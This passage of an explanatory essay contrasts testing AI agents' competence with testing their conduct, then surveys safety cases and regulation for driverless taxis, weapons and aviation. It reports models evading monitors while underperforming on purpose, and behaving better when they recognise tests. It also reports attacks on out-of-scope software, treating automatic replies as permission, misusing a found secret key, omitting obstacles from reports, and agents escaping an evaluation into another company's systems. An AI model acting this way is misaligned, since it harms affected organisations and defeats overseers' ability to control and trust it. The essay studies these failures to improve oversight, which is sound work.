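An operator also needs to know whether an agent that has done a task once will do it again. OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, allow a rough calculation. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives the share of tasks that each model solved:

| Model | In one attempt | Within four attempts |
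|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

If Sol had the same chance on every task and its attempts were independent, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%. They raised it only to 68.7%, so most of its failures came from tasks that it failed every time. For Astra, the reverse is true. It failed 12% of attempts but only 0.8% of tasks four times in a row, so more than nine in ten of its failures were on tasks that it also solved. (This assumes that the first column averages over the same four attempts.)

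These two kinds of failure need different remedies. Retrying helps with Astra's failures if someone can recognise a wrong answer and a failed attempt does no damage. An operator who gets only one attempt cares more about the share of tasks that Astra solves all four times, which could be anywhere from 54% to 84% based on the published figures.

Consistency on long tasks improved quickly during 2026. AISI tests whether agents can break into simulated computer networks, one of which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. In December, AISI published results for a harder network called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in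 all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, and Sol in none.

By the exact method used for the robot arms, 12 successes in 12 runs give a lower bound of 73.5% on the true success rate, but only for this network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the network was easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. All the runs had that error, so repeating them couldn't show how much it helped.

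### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Zero Energy measures what the models can do when instructed to attack a network. This is separate from their propensity or disposition, the terms researchers use for what models tend to do when nobody has asked for an attack.

One honest success proves that an agent can solve a particular problem, but no number of good runs proves that it never attacks a system without permission, because that claim covers every situation it might meet. The case for a reversed order of difficulty starts from this difference.

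The argument is correct, but it compares an easy claim about competence with a hard one about conduct. Competence also includes reliability, and one success doesn't show that an agent succeeds 99% of the time. As with the robot arms, showing that takes about 300 runs without a failure. Showing that the agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of runs takes the same number without a violation. In both cases, the runs have to resemble the situations in which people will use the agent.

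A better reason to expect a reversal is that an agent may detect that it is being tested. This can make it behave better than it otherwise would, but it can't give the agent a skill it lacks, though the agent might cheat to raise its score. Once cheating has been ruled out, high scores for task performance are therefore stronger evidence of competence than high scores for conduct are of ethical behaviour.

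Low competence scores can be misleading because testers can easily underestimate an agent. Evaluations usually cap how much computing an agent may use, and AISI has shown that raising the cap changes which tasks agents can solve. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that even after two had done so, AISI described the results as the models' minimum capabilities.

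An agent could also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests in which Astra did this without being detected by OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the tests show that Astra can do this but not that it tends to.

The harm from underestimating an agent depends on the purpose of the test. If an agent is better at bookkeeping than the tests suggested, its owner has lost some business, but if testers wrongly conclude that it can't break into networks, they may leave out a safeguard. Proving that an agent lacks a dangerous skill is therefore about as hard as proving that it has a good disposition.

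### Agents that recognise a test

Some of the evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming in a test. For the model o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

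A short calculation shows how much recognition can hide. Suppose an agent recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it breaks a rule in a share r of all test runs, its rate when it doesn't recognise a test is

r/(1 − a)

If an agent avoids violations whenever it recognises a test, its true violation rate is twice the measured rate when it recognises half its tests, and 100 times the measured rate when it recognises 99% of them. If testers see no violations, only the unrecognised runs count towards the 3/n rule, so 3,000 clean runs with 99% recognition count as about 30.

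In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. If it did so equally often in the labelling task and falsified no labels in those runs, its rate in the remaining runs would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's, so the awareness it expressed can't explain the difference.

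Unexpressed awareness of being tested might explain more of it. Researchers check whether a model recognises a test by reading its chain of thought, and Astra has more control over its reasoning than earlier models. When OpenAI told the models to alter their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. An agent may also recognise tests more often in the situations that give it the most incentive to misbehave. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning how far its aims match what people intend.

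OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by using realistic tasks. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had already given to agents, restarted each from the same point with Sol and with Astra, and simulated what the agents' tools would return. A monitoring model then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

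That is probably the best evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol at ordinary work, but it doesn't show that Astra behaves well enough. At the measured rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

### Two tests that rank the models in opposite orders

OpenAI also tested whether its models respect restrictions. One test placed an extra vulnerable service near a very hard hacking exercise, where attacking it would have been a shortcut but was clearly outside the task. In September 2026, AISI published results from a similar situation. Its simulated exercise was also very hard and earlier attempts had failed, but this time internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI counted how often a model completed an attack on outside software. Other language models simulated everything on the supposed internet, so no real system was at risk. The results were:

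| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or a denial of access | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the extra service | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed an attack on outside software | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

(The AISI figures are from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).)

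The last two rows concern nearly the same rule, that an agent struggling with a hard hacking task should not attack anything without permission. Astra never broke the rule in OpenAI's test, but broke it in more than a quarter of runs in the other, where it did worse than the model it replaced. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have expected it to do better. Good conduct in one situation is weak evidence of good conduct in a slightly different one, much as a robot arm's success with one camera position is weak evidence that it will succeed with another. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in these tests doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

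The wording of the task made a large difference. In AISI runs described in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The 29.2% that AISI later published presumably comes from a different set of runs.) Much of the problem was therefore an incomplete requirement, which is a matter of validation. Two violations in 500 runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, which is high for an action this serious.

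In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning covered the scope of the task every time, so carelessness doesn't explain the violations. Astra often sent requests for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when its reasoning included the point that the reply was probably automatic. In the earlier school-bus formula, these violations count towards q, the rate at which a system breaks a rule despite correct information. Testers can estimate q for a language model but can't prove that it is zero.

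Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model recognises a simulation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, sometimes with good reason. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as simulated, the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI couldn't determine how much this mattered.

Real incidents make that explanation less reassuring. Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models were told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An agent that is willing to attack any system it believes is simulated is dangerous whenever that belief is wrong.

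### A shelved model and its successor

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. The model was better than its predecessors in some respects. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in staying within its permitted scope and authority and in telling users what work it had done, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, which cites AFP.

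Tests of conduct are good at finding faults, since a few clear violations may be enough to stop a release, but it is harder to clear the next model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, a fault close to one Jain had described in GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising tests.

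GPT-6.2's scores support a weaker conclusion than the same scores would for a model that recognised tests less often. The commentary goes further, arguing that similar scores from a newer model mean a decline, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The evidence does not establish this, since nobody has measured how much of GPT-6.2's good behaviour depends on recognising tests.

Some behaviour may appear only after testing ends. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged only during the monitored use that followed. Long runs with network access were hard to reproduce in a short review. The institute recommends releasing such models in stages and monitoring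 them closely at each stage.

### Limits outside the model

An operator can enforce some rules by limiting what an agent can do, rather than relying on its disposition. An agent without a network connection can't attack a distant server, and one without a payment card can't spend money. Engineers can check these limits, like the external monitors described earlier, without understanding the neural network. For rules enforced this way, the ethical constraint is again easier to verify than competence.

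During an AISI cyber evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The task instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, according to OpenAI. However, AISI had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, which meant that staying in scope depended on the agents' choices. AISI has since been reviewing its tests so that containment no longer depends on those choices, according to SecurityBrief UK.

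However, permissions can't express every rule. An agent that is allowed to send reports can send a misleading one, and honest reporting was one of the areas where OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. An agent can also use the access it needs for its work for other purposes. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in the service's settings and used it to read messages without authorisation. The operator could have hidden the key, but would have had to predict that the agent would look for it.

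The barrier also has to withstand the agent. When OpenAI deliberately left gaps in its automatic safety reviewer, Sol exploited them in 0.3% of runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zero Energy is also relevant, because the protections that keep an intruder out of a network are much like those that keep an agent in. In Zero Energy, Sol never got through these protections, but the next model did in every completed run. An operator that has tested a barrier against one model may therefore need to test it again before running the next model behind it.

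## Combining the evidence in safety cases and regulation

A city deciding whether to admit a driverless taxi may have a proof about the taxi's decision rules, trials of its cameras, millions of simulated trips and a short driving record. These have no common unit, so the city can't add them up. Engineers instead write an assurance case, which explains what each piece of evidence is supposed to show and why the pieces together justify letting the taxi drive. An assurance case that deals only with safety is called a safety case.

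Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. A case starts with a claim about the system and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. At each division, an argument explains why the sub-claims are enough to support the claim above them. The reasoning is defeasible, meaning new information can overturn it, so a good case also lists known doubts.

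### A short case for the taxi

Suppose the city will admit the taxi if it has no more injury crashes than careful human drivers and passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000. A much simplified case has a competence branch (C), a school-bus branch (S) and a claim about perception (P):

| Claim | Support | Known doubts |
|---|---|---|
| C. The taxi has no more injury crashes than careful human drivers | C1 and P | |
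| C1. With correct information, it drives safely | Simulation searches, track trials, record of earlier versions | The searches cover only some situations, and the software has changed |
| S. It passes fewer than 1 stopped school bus in 10,000 | S1, S2 and P | |
| S1. It never chooses to pass a bus if it believes the stop arm is out | Proof by a model checker | The proof assumes that the brakes work |
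| S2. The programmed rule matches the law | Lawyers' review | State law may be vague |
| P. In the declared conditions, it detects the people, vehicles and signals that matter | Trials with parked buses, labelled test images | Low sun, dirty cameras, retraining |

Both branches depend on P. However good the proof behind S1 is, the 3/n rule still requires about 30,000 representative encounters without a missed bus to support S.

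Sharing a claim also makes it more likely that both branches fail together. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident in P and 95% confident in the rest of each branch, and that a branch fails if P is false:

1. Confidence in each branch is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%.
2. If the assessor treats the branches as independent, the chance that both fail is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%.
3. In fact both fail whenever P is false, so the chance is just over 20%.

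Making the school-bus proof perfect would raise confidence in that branch from 76% to 80% and leave the other unchanged. Raising confidence in P from 80% to 90% would lift both to about 86%. (The branches don't need exactly the same things from perception. A taxi that sees a bus but misses its stop arm can still avoid hitting the bus. But low sun that blinds the cameras threatens both.)

### Standards for driving and learned components

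Several published standards and methods help engineers write the competence branch. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must address. It doesn't set a pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate, so developers must choose and defend their own.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, for example when low sun hides a stop arm from a working camera. Engineers look for conditions that trigger these dangers, reduce the risk from those they know about, and test for ones they don't. The standard suits P well, but no test can show that engineers have found every such condition.

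AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers a single learned component. For the stop-arm detector, it works roughly like this:

1. Engineers decide what the detector must do for the taxi to be safe, such as missing at most one stopped bus in 10,000.
2. They turn this into requirements for the network, such as detecting the arm from 40 metres in heavy rain.
3. They show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
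4. They train the network and record their choices.
5. They verify it on data that its developers didn't use.
6. They check that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the taxi.

Each step produces part of the argument for P. AMLAS can start from the school-bus rule as easily as from collisions, because both lead to a requirement for the detector. None of these documents establishes whether the taxi company treats districts fairly or what it owes the drivers it replaces.

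### An ethics assurance argument

Porter and colleagues extend the assurance case to such questions. Their top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. They work through an imagined taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station within an area five miles wide:

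1. Assessors list the benefits for each group, including passengers, pedestrians, residents, workers, the companies and the council.
2. They list the risks to each group and estimate how likely and how severe each one is.
3. They look for undue limits on people's control over their own lives. For example, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.
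4. They compare who benefits with who bears the risks. No group may bear risks without any benefit, so human taxi drivers who lose work would need compensation or some other benefit.
5. A mixed team, including the people affected or their representatives, adjusts the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise to accept it.

The school-bus rule would come under the second step because it protects children from harm, and so would ordinary collisions. Porter and colleagues regard safety as part of ethics, and the likelihood of each harm must be estimated from empirical evidence. Their ethical argument therefore depends on the same perception trials as the competence branch.

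Unlike the earlier steps, the last two raise questions that trials can't answer, such as how much compensation a taxi driver should get or whether residents should accept more traffic for cleaner air. The pattern mainly helps people agree on requirements, which is validation. It offers little help with verifying them, because Porter and colleagues don't describe how to carry out the analysis at each stage or specify what level of risk is tolerable for harms such as loss of privacy. They had also not yet tried the pattern on a real system.

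### Licences that widen with the evidence

A safety case that covers every condition may need more evidence than anyone can collect before the system is released. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) propose licensing autonomous systems for particular missions in particular conditions, much as people need different licences to drive a motorcycle and a bus. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation that advises the government.

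Their example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. Its licences might therefore come in this order:

1. light winds over flat ground
2. stronger winds over flat ground, and separately light winds among obstacles
3. both together

The last stage needs its own evidence because a drone that can handle wind and obstacles separately may still fail when it meets both at once, as the robot arms often did when researchers changed two factors together.

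Testers collect the evidence by comparing the drone's behaviour with an independent standard of good behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. The oracle needs an answer key, a way of grading and a score. It is often easier to build than the system it judges. For example, recognising that a vehicle is stuck is easier than finding a good path through rough terrain.

An oracle has to stay independent of the system it checks. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787 in which developers built the check for misaligned transponder data into the software that repaired the misalignment. Nobody then monitored the repair software, so the developers didn't know how often misalignment happened or how long recovery took.

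If a licensed system learns or receives new software, testers have to renew the licence. They may widen or narrow it, or reset the system to its earlier state. Tate and colleagues admit that existing work offers few practical ways to combine licences for separate parts into one for the whole system. Another obstacle is that the military bodies that certify the safety of weapons and software work largely separately from those that develop and test them, according to a later summary from the Institute for Defense Analyses.

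Experience under a narrow licence may provide no evidence about how the system would behave under the next one. If the city first admits the taxi only outside school hours, the taxi could drive ten million miles and hardly ever meet a stopped school bus. Those miles would strengthen the competence branch without testing the school-bus rule. Engineers could collect the missing evidence by running the software in cars with human drivers during school hours and recording what it would have done.

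### Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets a vehicle drive itself on British roads only if it can do so "safely and legally". The Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles and proposes that standard as the minimum.

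The draft sets no numerical target such as a maximum collision rate. The government gives several reasons:

- British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
- Risk varies between types of road, and collision records for some police areas are unreliable.
- Collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

Assessors would judge how a vehicle behaves, including whether it obeys traffic law, anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human learners. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing vehicles with a human driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

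The government expects vehicles that show careful and competent behaviour to be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument, because a small change in conditions can degrade a learned component's performance far more than a human driver's. A behavioural test therefore has to cover many more conditions than a human driving test, or be supplemented with simulation and other evidence.

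The Act formally separates competence from legal compliance, but assessors would examine them together. The principles are meant to guide the judgement of whether a vehicle can travel safely, and the first is to obey traffic law, so passing a stopped vehicle unlawfully could count against both "safely" and "legally". Under another principle, no group of road users should face a disproportionate increase in risk, which makes fairness part of the safety assessment too.

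A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would also require a structured safety case, but governments had not yet adopted it when the draft appeared. The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The UK government's 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives a target of the second half of 2027 for the detailed regulations, so these requirements aren't final.

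### Autonomous weapons in the United States

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. The tests must also show that the weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stops or asks for instructions. Military lawyers separately review whether the weapon is lawful. This division between testing and legal review may change when the Pentagon finishes rewriting the policy.

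The testers already check some prohibitions, such as the one on attacking outside the area, along with performance. The lawyers need the testers' results because they can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it mistakes one for the other. As with the taxi, two reviews with different purposes use the same evidence about perception.

The Defense Department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, recommends dividing the mission and the system into parts, testing repeatedly and combining the results. It warns that components whose workings testers can't inspect may perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. It also says the department's measures of how well people and machines work together are immature. That is a serious gap, because the directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators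 exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

### Machine learning in European aviation

European aviation rules separate competence from ethics more explicitly. A conference paper by EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes "AI assurance" and ethics as separate themes. AI assurance requires evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions, which is close to competence. Ethics covers fairness, discrimination and public confidence. EASA says the themes are most useful when authorities consider them together.

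*The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a set of slides by Waller, an EASA official, lists three aims for the proposed ethics assessment: to avoid unfair bias, to prevent systems that cooperate with people from manipulating them or making them dependent, and to rule out socially unacceptable features. The assessment therefore concerns different problems from passing a school bus. A drone's duty to stay out of closed airspace would presumably come under AI assurance instead.

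Before writing the proposal, EASA asked 231 aviation professionals how comfortable they were with uses such as monitoring pilots' physiological data, how much they trusted these uses and whether they would accept them. The average rating was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and 93% wanted pilot monitoring to be regulated. Such a survey can help regulators choose requirements, but it can't show that a system meets them. It also left out passengers, whose priorities may differ.

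EASA asks for effort in proportion to risk. A tool may need no approval if people independently verify everything it produces. For the same reason, engineers have to prove less about a neural network when it has a reliable external monitor.

EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, not aircraft that fly without human involvement. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, EASA had not yet published its replies in September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 also covers more advanced automation, but it is not yet law.

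### Cases written to persuade

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. Critics say this encourages them to look for evidence that the system is safe and to stop once they have enough.

In 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The organisations responsible for the aircraft had recently completed a safety case for it. In 2009, a review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had treated the safety case as paperwork, missed serious dangers in the design and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

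Selective evidence can mislead even if every piece of it is true. Suppose the taxi passes one stopped bus in 1,000, just over the limit. A test of 3,000 encounters has a 5% chance of finding no violations. If the developer runs five such tests, the chance that at least one finds none is 23%. A safety case that included only that test would look as strong as one from a developer who had run no others.

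Some facts persuade people without being evidence about the system. Tate describes how American Airlines, when it brought back the Boeing 737 Max, announced that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators. Tate argues that different audiences need different arguments, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats reassurance as proof that the system is safe.

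The consultancy NCC Group warns that when regulation sets only a broad goal, "safe enough" can come to mean whatever is easiest to measure. For example, a taxi company might report smooth braking and few complaints because nobody has counted its encounters with school buses.

Several remedies address these faults. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Developers can register tests in advance and report all of them, as medical researchers do with trials. They can also state each doubt next to the claim it threatens, as in the taxi's table, and explain what would resolve it. Following earlier practice in safety engineering, Porter and colleagues separate the main argument from a second one, which explains why readers should trust the ethical principles used in the first. An independent assessor can then try to refute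 both.

There is little evidence about how well these remedies work. Testing a remedy would require an experiment that compares how many faults assessors find with and without it when they review cases for systems with known faults. Calculating confidence in an argument, as in the example of 80% and 95% above, cannot replace such an experiment. In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence. They found little evidence that the methods give trustworthy results and showed that they can produce implausible ones.

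Outside observation has a better record. The Austin school district's cameras showed that Waymo's software updates hadn't stopped its cars from passing school buses. The district had no stake in the outcome of Waymo's argument, and its footage was a direct test of the updates. A regulator could require such a check in every case by naming in advance the observation that would refute each important claim and giving someone other than the developer the means to make that observation.
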